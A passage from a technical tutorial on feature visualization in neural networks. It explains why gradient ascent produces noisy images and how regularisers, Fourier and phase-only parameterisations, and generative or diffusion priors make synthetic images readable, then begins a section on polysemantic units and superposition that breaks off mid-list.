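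Part of the reason is the number of pixels. If the activation's slope with respect to each of the 154,587 values is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by 0.5 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 773 in total, although each change adds only 0.005. This explains how meaningless images can activate a unit strongly, but not why they contain so much fine detail.

Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the fine detail. As mentioned earlier, the first layer's coarsest edge filters have an average activation of 90, about 17 times the 5.4 of its finest, across all image positions and four separately trained networks. The team attributes this difference to natural images, in which coarse patterns carry more energy than fine ones. They suspect that the second layer compensates with larger weights for the fine filters. If so, backpropagation multiplies by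 those weights on the way back to the pixels, and the gradient contains mostly fine patterns.

The four-pixel example shows how large the effect could be. If the fine filter's weight is 17 instead of 3, the slopes become −18, 16, −16 and 18. One step of size 0.01 from an almost even grey adds (−0.18, 0.16, −0.16, 0.18), an almost purely alternating pattern. This raises the fine filter's output by 0.68 and the coarse filter's by 0.04, a ratio of 17 to 1. In photographs, the coarse filter would be 17 times as strong as the fine one, so the step favours the fine filter almost 300 times more than photographs do.

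The explanation assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole distribution, which the team had found to be true of most units. However, they infer the larger weights and do not report measuring them. Comparing second-layer units' weights on coarse and fine filters would test the explanation directly.

*Feature Visualization* proposes another cause, which could act alongside the first. Many networks move a filter two or more pixels at a time, or keep only the largest value in each small group (pooling). If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the rest lie under one. With equal weights, the slopes would alternate between 2 and 1 whatever the unit detects. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard in the gradient. Repeating the search in a network that has no pooling and moves its filters one pixel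 at a time would help separate the two causes.

### Decay and blur

Yosinski and colleagues tested four operators, each of which corrects a different fault. L2 decay is the shrinking used above:

r(x) = (1 − θ) x

With θ at 0.1, the decay subtracts 1 from a value of 10 but only 0.01 from a value of 0.1, so it mainly prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. If θ is too large, the decay removes the picture as fast as the gradient builds it. In the four-pixel example, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the final activation from 36 to 4. In the real network, strong decay made the search fail altogether, probably because a deep unit's activation can stay at 0 on a very faint image, and its slopes are then 0 as well.

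Gaussian blur corrects the excess of fine detail:

r(x) = GaussianBlur(x, width)

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A simple version gives the pixel a weight of ½ and each of the two neighbours beside it a weight of ¼. On a long row that alternates between −1 and 1, this produces 0 everywhere, so the fine pattern disappears in one pass. On a row that changes once from −1 to 1, the two pixels at the border become −½ and ½. The edge remains but is softer, and further passes soften it more.

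Blurring is the slowest of the four operators, so the team applied it only every fourth step in their chosen settings. This makes little difference, because four blurs of width 0.5 have the same effect as one of width 1.0.

But blur smooths the sharp edges of real objects as well as noise. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2016 that it left the pictures too blurry. They preferred a penalty on total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels), which smooths an image but preserves edges better. Blur worked equally well if they reduced its width during the run and also shifted the image at random between steps. Heavy smoothing tends to produce a single blurred object in the middle of the picture, so they also tried starting with it and then sharpening mainly the centre, which gave fewer repeated fragments.

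Researchers still use these penalties. *SALVE* (2025) synthesises images for features learned by a sparse autoencoder, starting from random noise. It combines an L2 penalty with a total variation penalty and randomly transforms the image at each step.

### Clipping pixels

After decay and blur, the image has moderate, smooth values, but hardly any of them are 0. The activation has some slope with respect to almost every pixel, so the search also fills the background with faint patterns that raise the activation slightly. The other two operators remove these patterns by setting pixels to 0.

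Clipping by norm removes the faintest pixels. A pixel's norm is the square root of the sum of its three squared colour values:

r(x)ⱼ = 0 if the norm of pixel j is below the θ-th percentile of all norms, and xⱼ otherwise

Setting θ to 50 changes the fainter half of the pixels to 0. However, a pixel's strength doesn't always show how much it matters to the unit.

Clipping by contribution addresses this by removing the pixels with the least effect on the activation. The exact contribution of pixel j is |aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x₋ⱼ)|, where x₋ⱼ is the same image with pixel j set to 0. Measuring this for every pixel would take 51,529 extra runs of the network at each clipping. The team estimates it from the gradient instead. For a small change, the activation changes by approximately the slope times the size of the change. Setting a value xⱼ to 0 changes it by −xⱼ, so

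aᵢ(x₋ⱼ) ≈ aᵢ(x) − xⱼ ∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ

and therefore

aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x₋ⱼ) ≈ xⱼ ∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ

A colour pixel has three values, so the software adds the three products of value and slope and takes the absolute value of the sum. One backward pass gives an estimate for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the same linear approximation to find which pixels of a photograph matter to a class, but ranked them by slope alone. Multiplying by the value gives a pixel that is already at 0 an estimate of 0, even if its slope is steep, because removing it would change nothing.

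The estimate can be wrong when the change is large. Suppose a unit's activation is 2p + 3q − 4, or 0 if that is negative, and both pixels are at 1. The activation is 1, and the estimated contributions are 2 and 3. Setting either pixel to 0 lowers the activation from 1 to 0, so each actually contributes 1.

Because the operator takes the absolute value, it keeps pixels whose removal would raise the activation strongly. The team left these pixels to gradient ascent, which already corrects them gradually, to avoid large jumps that would take the image outside the range where the approximation holds.

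Too much clipping of either kind made the pictures harder to interpret. A clipped pixel restarts from 0 and may have only one step to rise above the threshold before the next clipping. Strong clipping therefore probably favours the parts of the picture that appear first and prevents the rest from developing.

### Four settings out of 300

Each operator helped on its own, but combinations worked better. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, reviewed the images and kept four of the combinations. The letters in the table are only labels.

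| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Norm percentile | Contribution percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | no blur | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

For the gorilla class, setting A shows only a few important regions, B shows fine patterns and C shows coarse ones. The team considers C the best single setting but recommends looking at all four together. C relies almost entirely on blur, because it has no clipping and its decay is so weak that 1,000 steps would shrink a value by only about 10 per cent.

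Yosinski and colleagues chose these settings by eye because they produced recognisable pictures, then picked interpretable examples for the figure. The pictures therefore aren't independent evidence that the network has learned recognisable objects, even though the team reports that one can guess the class from them in nearly every case. The team would probably have rejected a setting that produced less familiar shapes, even if the unit does respond to those shapes.

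The problem is limited because the team did not tune the settings separately for each unit, and used C for all the hidden units shown in the main text. Differences between two units under the same setting are therefore still some evidence about the units. The team also printed one picture for every channel of the five convolutional layers and put nine for every unit online, so readers can check cases that nobody selected.

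A fairer test of recognisability would choose the settings using some classes, then ask people who don't know the answers to identify pictures of other classes. This is possible for the output layer, where every unit has a name, but hidden units have no correct answer to compare with. Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in 2016 when they compared their pictures with those of earlier methods. They used the classes that earlier papers had illustrated, to avoid choosing favourable ones, but acknowledged that the comparison was still subjective.

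### What to maximise

As in the dataset search, the target in a hidden layer can be a single neuron or a whole channel. A neuron's slopes are 0 outside the image patch that feeds into it, so the picture develops only there. Maximising a channel's average rewards the pattern it detects at every position, which tends to fill the image with copies of that pattern. *Feature Visualization* used whole channels for most of its pictures.

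For an output class, the choice is between the raw score and the probability. The network calculates the probability from the scores with the softmax function:

P(class) = exp(S of that class) / (the sum of exp(S) over all classes)

Suppose there are three classes, including gorilla, and each has a score of 2, so that each has a probability of 33 per cent. Raising the gorilla score to 4 raises its probability to 79 per cent, but so does lowering the other two scores to 0, which doesn't make the image any more like a gorilla. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score. They also tried maximising the probability and got poorer pictures.

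*Feature Visualization* reports the same difference in the pictures but treats the reason as less certain, and suggests that the softmax may be harder to optimise. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own score is P(1 − P). This is about 0.001 both when the probability is 0.1 per cent, as for an undecided network with 1,000 classes, and when it is 99.9 per cent. The search therefore has very little slope to follow at either end. A mathematically equivalent target that is usually easier to optimise gave no better pictures, which is weak evidence against this suggestion.

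The raw score shows what raises a unit's activation, but not necessarily what distinguishes the unit from its neighbours. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image synthesised for the hartebeest class is likely to activate the impala unit too, because the two antelopes look alike, and may even activate it more. To find what distinguishes a unit, they recommend using the softmax or its logarithm, either of which can also be calculated across the units of a hidden layer.

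Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, maximised a target that compares one unit with others. TRIBE v2 uses a video model's activations to predict brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Bladon and Bent treated the average prediction for a brain region as the unit. They maximised this average minus the average for the rest of the surface, because predictions for nearby regions are correlated and maximising one region's average alone tended to raise many others.

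Even so, the pictures for two of the seven regions produced a higher prediction in a neighbouring region than in their target. The picture for visual area V3 produced a prediction of 0.179 in V3 and 0.251 in V4, and the picture for V2 produced 0.138 in V2 and 0.158 in V1. The paper's caption lists only V3 as an exception, but its table shows both. Subtracting an average over the whole surface does little to prevent a high prediction in one similar neighbour, so a finished picture is worth checking against the other units individually.

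### Why one run is not enough

Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A different starting image may lead to a different maximum, so a single run shows one possible preferred input. Simonyan and colleagues always started from an image of zeros and published one picture per class. Yosinski and colleagues used random starts and made nine pictures per unit, because the differences between them indicate what can vary without reducing the unit's response. In their examples, the pictures for a unit varied more in later layers, and the variation increased greatly between conv5 and the first fully connected layer.

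In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues started the search from averages of 15 similar photographs instead of random noise, using a different average for each kind of photograph that activated the unit. For output units, different starts often led to different pictures. The restaurant unit, for example, gave dining rooms from some starts and plates of food from others. But many units in the first two fully connected layers gave nearly the same picture from every start. One unit produced a yellow dog whether the search began from averaged photographs of photocopiers or of trucks.

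This is hard to reconcile with the large variation the 2015 team saw in the first of those layers. The two papers used different regularisers and starting images, and the 2015 team picked its examples by hand to show diversity.

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects only one thing. One unit in the first fully connected layer responded strongly to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, yet the search kept producing something like a turtle wearing goggles. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unit combines several concepts or detects some shape that all these images share. Runs that produce clearly different pictures are more informative, since each picture activates the unit. Later methods add a term that makes the pictures differ from one another.

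When several pictures are available, the one with the highest activation is not necessarily the best to keep. Bladon and Bent ran five searches of 3,000 steps for each brain region. For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, all five searches produced facial features in different arrangements. The clearest face they obtained, with a defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, did not have the highest activation.

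The colour version of the optimised picture reached an activation of 0.343 and the greyscale version 0.339, but the colour picture had fine texture laid over the face. A photograph of a face reached only 0.080, and random noise −0.020. All the optimised pictures therefore activate the unit far more than an ordinary input does, and small differences between their activations are a poor guide to which one is most informative.

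Bladon and Bent advise choosing representative pictures by inspection. This makes figures more readable, but it brings back the problem with the 2015 settings, because someone who expects a face will choose the picture that looks most like one. In their own figure, which shows five runs for each region, they replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their software had ever produced, as they disclose in the caption. Readers therefore can't use the face column to judge how often an ordinary run produces such a clear face.

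Even repeated runs from the same random seed produced different pictures, because of rounding differences on the graphics processor. Showing every run with its activation lets readers see the typical result and the spread. If there is room for only one picture, the caption can give the number of runs and the reason for choosing that one.

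## Keeping synthetic images readable in modern networks

The four operators of 2015 kept images readable in a network with eight layers, but deeper networks needed something stronger. Every method for deeper networks requires choosing how strong to make the image prior (the assumption about what images look like). A weak prior lets noise into the picture, while a strong one makes the picture look realistic but may add content that doesn't come from the unit.

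### What a prior does to the result

Penalties are priors too. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation, R a penalty and λ its weight, is the same as choosing the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) does the work of a prior. An invented example with three candidate images shows how much depends on λ:

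| Image | Activation | Penalty | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40 | 60 | 40 | 10 | −80 |
| Fur texture | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Dog on a lawn | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |

The noise has the highest total without a penalty, the fur has the highest at λ = 0.5, and the dog on a lawn has the highest at λ = 2. Someone who sees only the last picture might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to grass, which is there because photographs of dogs often contain it.

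*Feature Visualization* orders the methods from weak to strong regularisation. Unregularised search comes first, followed by penalties on fine detail, random transformations and learned priors. Dataset search comes last because it returns only real photographs.

### Random transformations

The software can randomly shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step and calculate the gradient for the altered version. The search then maximises the average activation over these alterations, so a pattern scores highly only if it still activates the unit after a small change.

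Fine patterns usually fail this test. Suppose one neuron has eight weights in a row, four of −1 followed by four of +1, and another has eight weights that alternate between −1 and +1. Each gives an activation of 8 for an image that matches its weights exactly. If the image moves by one pixel, the first neuron gives 6, but the second gives −8, which the network replaces with 0. Averaged over the two positions, the coarse pattern scores 7 and the fine pattern scores 4.

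For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* applied these operations in order at each of 2,560 steps:

- pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges;
- shift it by up to 16 pixels;
- resize it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
- rotate it by up to 5 degrees;
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels;
- crop the padding.

Even small transformations suppress much of the noise. They also weaken any fine pattern that the unit detects, so a unit that detects closely woven cloth may seem less specific than it is.

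### Searching in waves instead of pixels

An image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to ripples a couple of pixels wide. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. In the Fourier parameterisation, the search changes these amounts and leaves the pixels to follow:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds one adjustable number per wave, w holds fixed weights that are large for coarse waves and small for fine ones, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels.

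The weights counteract the excess of fine detail in the gradient. In the earlier four-pixel example, a unit with a weight of 17 on its fine filter made each step change the fine pattern 17 times as much as the coarse one. Setting w to 1 for the coarse wave and 1/17 for the fine one divides both the slope for the fine wave and that wave's effect on the pixels by 17. Each step now changes the fine pattern 289 times less than before, which is one seventeenth as much as the coarse pattern, the same proportion as in that example's photographs.

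Colours need a similar correction, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and uses a Cholesky decomposition to define new variables that are uncorrelated. With only red and green, equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, this gives

red = u₁

green = 0.9u₁ + 0.44u₂

Raising u₁ brightens both colours together, as brighter lighting would. Changing u₂ alters the hue but has less than half the effect, so unusual colours take longer to appear.

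The new variables change the route of the search but not which images maximise the activation, so noisy images score as highly as before. It is unclear whether the search reaches the same local maximum faster or ends at a different one. Pictures kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests slow progress towards the same maximum. But the new variables also seemed to reduce fine noise when every other regulariser was off, which suggests that the search ends at a different one.

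### Making the pictures differ

To stop repeated runs from all showing the same thing, *Feature Visualization* optimises a group of pictures together and adds a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. For each picture, the software calculates a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = the sum, over all positions, of (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

The matrix records which channels are active together, but not where. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between these matrices over all pairs of pictures. Suppose one picture activates a fur channel at ten positions and an eye channel at ten others, while another activates only the fur channel, at ten positions. If each of these activations is 1, the similarity is 0.71, compared with 1 for identical pictures. Moving the fur to another corner would leave the similarity unchanged, so the search has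 to vary the content.

This corrected a mistaken label for unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a. The ordinary picture showed two eyes and edges that curved downwards, so the unit looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur texture. The unit's top photographs broadly agreed. They included a spoon, which should not activate a dog-head detector but was close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate this unit.

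For another unit, the diverse pictures showed several kinds of ball, and for a third they showed cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term can also add unrelated details, including eyes, which is a problem because eyes were the misleading detail in unit 143. It also doesn't separate the results neatly, so footballs may blend into golf balls. Researchers still need the photographs to check which differences matter.

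### Image generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-written rules with a learned prior. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. They trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations each one produces in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The rebuilt image had to match the photograph's pixels and its activations in a comparison network, and to be mistaken for real by another network that was learning to tell real images from generated ones.

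To visualise a unit, the software starts with a code and passes it through the generator to make an image. It passes this image through the network under study, reads the unit's activation, and sends the gradient back through both networks to the code. Only the code changes:

y* = argmax over y of [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

G is the generator, a is the unit's activation, ‖y‖ is the size of the code, and λ is 0.005. The software also limits every number in the code to a range based on real photographs. Codes from convolutional layers produced images with repeated fragments. The team suspects this is because each number in such a code controls a small area, so nothing determines how many objects the whole picture should contain.

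The results were far more realistic than earlier pictures, but the realism could have come from the generator rather than the network being studied. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of photographs and altered copies of those 1,000 classes. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first network, had their colours swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator throughout, the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred. The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when these activate a unit strongly, and its prior does not supply all the structure, colour and sharpness.

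The team also tested the effect of viewpoint. Only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs showed a standard view of the bus, and the synthetic pictures did not show one. When the team moved the standard views into their own class and retrained the network, the synthetic pictures for that class showed the whole bus, with wheels and windows.

Neither test deals with the problem of the dog on the lawn. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture synthesised for the lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to attend to grass. That inference is stronger when the search uses a weak prior. Their generator learned from photographs in which mowers and grass presumably occur together, so it may add grass that the unit ignores. Replacing the grass with an even colour and measuring the activation again would show whether a particular unit responds to the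 grass.

The generator also drew human and animal faces badly. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, both of which have designs further from CaffeNet's. Training a new generator for every network would have taken a lot of computation.

### Why deeper networks brought the noise back

Searches without a learned prior also worked poorly on the same networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that deeper models need more and larger random transformations, and that no number of them is enough for modern designs such as the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and passes information between every pair of patches.

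To see what had gone wrong, they used the Fourier method on a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the strength of each wave. The pictures had much more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. They saw no such excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG. They suggest that the fixed weights w may no longer be able to hold back the fine waves in very deep models. This fits how the weights work, since they slow the growth of fine detail but set no limit on it, so the detail eventually builds up if the gradient keeps pushing in that direction.

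Synthetic images from modern networks can still be partly readable. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran a Fourier search with random transformations for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The images for the ladybird class showed red and black spots in all four networks. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. The search method could equally be the cause, and they report no scores or comparison with another method that would distinguish the two explanations.

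### Fixing the magnitudes

MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, removes the excess by setting the strength of every wave in advance. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO works as follows:

1. Calculate the average magnitude of each wave over a set of natural images. This has to be done only once.
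2. Start with random phases.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), add a little random noise and enlarge a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.
4. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and change only them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 256 steps in the paper's tests.

Phases alone can make recognisable objects because edges depend on how waves line up. The waves sin x, ⅓ sin 3x, ⅕ sin 5x and so on all rise through zero at x = 0, and together they form a sharp edge there. Shifting each wave by a random amount removes the edge without changing any wave's strength. Psychological experiments also suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

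MACO adds a transparency map with no extra computation. It averages the size of the gradient at each pixel over the whole run and fades out the areas the search hardly used.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 class pictures per network:

| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
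| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Recognised by six other networks, on average | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The plausibility distance measures how far a picture's activations are from those of real photographs of its class. FID compares whole collections of pictures in a similar way, and MACO's advantage over the Fourier method on it is small, at 2 to 8 per cent. The third measure, which uses the six networks, is the most convincing because those networks were not used to make the pictures.

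Pictures that resemble photographs score better on all three measures, but this resemblance can conflict with strong activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crop and the noise from MACO, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures became less plausible. They acknowledge that a useful picture may sometimes need to depart from the natural magnitudes, for instance to show that a model relies on something spurious. The same problem arises for a unit that detects fine mesh, because MACO gives its picture only as much fine detail as an average photograph has.

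They also tested whether the pictures help people, using 174 participants. In each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy that would activate a class unit more. Participants who had seen MACO pictures had 2 to 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly as those who had seen no synthetic pictures. Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing none. All the units were class outputs, so the study doesn't show how much MACO helps with hidden units.

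### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose distribution of activations in each channel matches that of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references are random photographs of the class when visualising a class, and the image patches that activate the unit most when visualising a hidden unit.

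The software sorts each channel's activations before comparing a synthetic image with a reference image. Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in the reference image, because it contains one eye. A synthetic image covered in eyes might give 9, 9, 9 and 9. The software compares the highest value with the highest, the next with the next, and so on. The squared differences are 0, 64, 81 and 81, an average of 56.5, and the search reduces this average by removing the extra eyes. The comparison therefore penalises repeated fragments, a common fault of other methods, unless real images contain them too. Sorting discards positions, so an image with the values 0, 9, 0 and 1 would match perfectly. This may be one reason why VITAL, like competing methods, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

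For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, but if it contributes nothing to a beak unit, its relevance is near zero and the weighted search is not pushed to draw it. This addresses the lawn problem directly, to the extent that the relevance estimates are accurate.

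The team used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify the class in each picture. For ResNet-50, CLIP was correct for 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures, 13 per cent of MACO's and 7 per cent of the Fourier method's, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. For one large vision transformer, VITAL scored 68 per cent and real photographs 65, so the measure evidently favours typical-looking pictures. In a study with 58 people, VITAL also did better than competing methods, including when participants described a picture in their own words without hints.

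MACO does much worse here than in its own paper, where Fel and colleagues reported that other networks recognised 91 per cent of the pictures made for ResNetV2. ResNet-50 recognised only 29 per cent of the MACO pictures that Görgün and colleagues made for it. The networks and image sizes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that MACO's results depend heavily on how it is set up.

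VITAL scores highly, but it uses reference images of the class or the unit's top patches to guide the picture. The picture is therefore partly a summary of a dataset search and misses the same things. For example, if a dog-face channel also responds to flowers but no reference image contains them, nothing leads VITAL to draw them.

### Sampling with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. Some methods use one as the prior and search for a text prompt that makes it produce a strongly activating image. *DEXTER* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for both hidden units and classes. The prompt limits what the search can find, since some units respond to things that are hard to put into words. Zhou and colleagues, a competing team, tried *DEXTER* on a single learned feature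 that seemed to detect wing-like shapes. *DEXTER*'s best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods.

Their own method, EnergyDPS, needs no prompt. It aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor exp(βs(x)) is the soft weighting described earlier for dataset searches. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this is the one closest to p by the Kullback–Leibler measure.

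For example, suppose 90 per cent of images have an activation of 0, 9.9 per cent an activation of 5 and 0.1 per cent an activation of 10. At β = 0.5, the shares become 40, 53 and 7 per cent. At β = 1, they are 2, 39 and 59 per cent. A noise image with an activation of 40 has its weight multiplied by about 2 × 10¹⁷, but if its probability under p is 1 in 10⁴⁰, it will still almost never appear.

Nobody can list all images and reweight them, so EnergyDPS changes the diffusion process instead. At each step, the software:

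1. estimates the finished image from the current noisy one;
2. passes this estimate through the network under study and measures the activation;
3. calculates how a change to the noisy image would change that activation;
4. removes some noise in the usual way;
5. moves the image a little in the direction that raises the activation.

If the activation exceeds a preset cap, the software skips the last step, so that the guidance doesn't overshoot.

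Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision model. The features came from a network related to the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features. Raters saw four pictures per feature without being told the method, described what the pictures had in common, and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. DiffExplainer is another method that searches for prompts.

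| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Human average in the paper | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The paper's human averages appear to leave out the fourth rater. Including all four gives 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which swaps the lower two but keeps EnergyDPS first. All six raters put EnergyDPS first, though the first human saw little difference between it and MACO. This was a small pilot by the team that developed the method. The scores measure how clearly four pictures share a theme, not whether the feature detects that theme.

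In another experiment, they guided the diffusion model towards both a feature and a text prompt about a great white shark. As they strengthened the prompt, the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Many different images can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly, and without a prompt, the diffusion model's prior has a large influence on which of them appears.

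Zhou and colleagues also replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result. Asking raters what the pictures show under each prior would be a more informative test, because getting a face for a candle feature would be a more serious fault than getting a slightly worse-looking candle.

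### Visualising a diffusion model's own units

Diffusion models can also be the networks under study. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) searched for preferred inputs inside a version of Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed form of the image. They searched this compressed form because sending gradients through the decoder that produces the pixels took about ten times as long and added checkerboard patterns.

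Without a suitable starting image, the search ended in fine noise for every unit tried. The starting image was made by steering, which means raising the unit's activation while the model generates a picture. The result can still resemble the starting image. For one feature that mostly produced human figures, the pictures at one stage of the generation process were plain and looked like the starting image.

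The older regularisers still helped, but not everywhere. Suppressing high frequencies in the gradient improved or matched nearly every result, and mild random transformations were useful throughout. Smoothing improved the pictures for ordinary channels but made those for learned features worse, so settings that work for one kind of unit may fail for another. In one case, the synthetic pictures helped explain a feature whose top dataset images had no object or texture in common. The synthetic pictures all had strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset images turned out to share that diagonal layout. The results were judged by eye, on a small number of units.

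### Choosing a method

The right prior depends on the user's goal. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour, such as a unit that responds to a watermark or an odd texture, needs a weak prior, because a strong one may replace the oddity with something more natural. Someone who wants to show other people roughly what a unit detects can use a stronger one.

| Purpose | Method | What it needs besides the network | Reported cost per picture |
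|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an older convolutional network | Fourier search, transformations and diversity term | Colour correlations | 2,560 steps |
| Exploring a deep network or vision transformer | MACO | Average magnitudes of natural images | 23 to 48 seconds |
| Illustrating what a unit's top examples share | VITAL | Reference images | 40 seconds for a class, 2 to 3 minutes for a hidden unit |
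| Comparing a learned feature's weak and strong responses | EnergyDPS | A diffusion model trained on suitable images | 96 seconds |

The times come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. On the same H100 graphics processor, Zhou and colleagues measured 48 seconds and about 8 gigabytes of memory for MACO, 96 seconds and 15 gigabytes for EnergyDPS, and 217 seconds and 26 gigabytes for DiffExplainer. Four EnergyDPS pictures for each of 1,000 features would therefore take about 107 hours.

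They list a dataset search as the slowest option, at 4,252 seconds, but this is the time for a full pass through ImageNet, which can record every feature in a layer. For 1,000 features, that is about four seconds each. It makes sense to run the search first and synthesise pictures only for the units that look interesting or puzzling.

EnergyDPS is worth the extra time when a feature's meaning seems to change with its activation. For one feature, low-activation pictures showed green surfaces and lines like a tennis court's, and high-activation pictures showed a tennis ball. A method that only maximises activation would probably have shown just the ball.

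To check an important claim about a unit, the user can make pictures with both a weak and a strong prior. If fur appears in both, it probably comes from the unit. If grass appears only with the strong prior, the user can paint over it and see whether the unit's activation falls.

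## Inspecting learned features and language models

Painting over the grass in a picture shows whether a unit responds to grass, but it doesn't help much with a unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as the GoogLeNet unit whose diverse pictures showed cats, foxes and cars (unit 55 of layer mixed4e). *Feature Visualization* takes units like this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong parts of a network to interpret.

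### Polysemantic units and superposition

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, as unit 55 does to foxes and cars. When unit 55 is bright in an activation viewer, the user can't tell from its activation alone whether the picture contains a fox or a car. Later layers also receive all the other channels, and the combination may distinguish the two.

A weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another, is a direction in the layer's activation space. If single neurons were the natural parts to study, they should be easier to interpret than random directions. The evidence for this is mixed. *Feature Visualization* cites Szegedy and colleagues, who found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who found neurons interpretable more often. The paper adds, from experience, that random directions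 often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. In the BERT experiments described earlier, annotators found patterns equally often for neurons and random directions.

The choice of recording point may explain part of the disagreement. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which creates an incentive during training to align meaningful directions with single neurons. The residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer, has no such function acting on it, so there is little reason to expect its individual numbers to be more meaningful than other directions.

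The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for polysemantic units. A network has to represent far more features than it has neurons, but only a few of them occur in any one input. According to the hypothesis, the network therefore represents each feature by a direction instead of a neuron, and the directions overlap somewhat.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers for each word, and training has produced three directions:

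- music: (1, 0)
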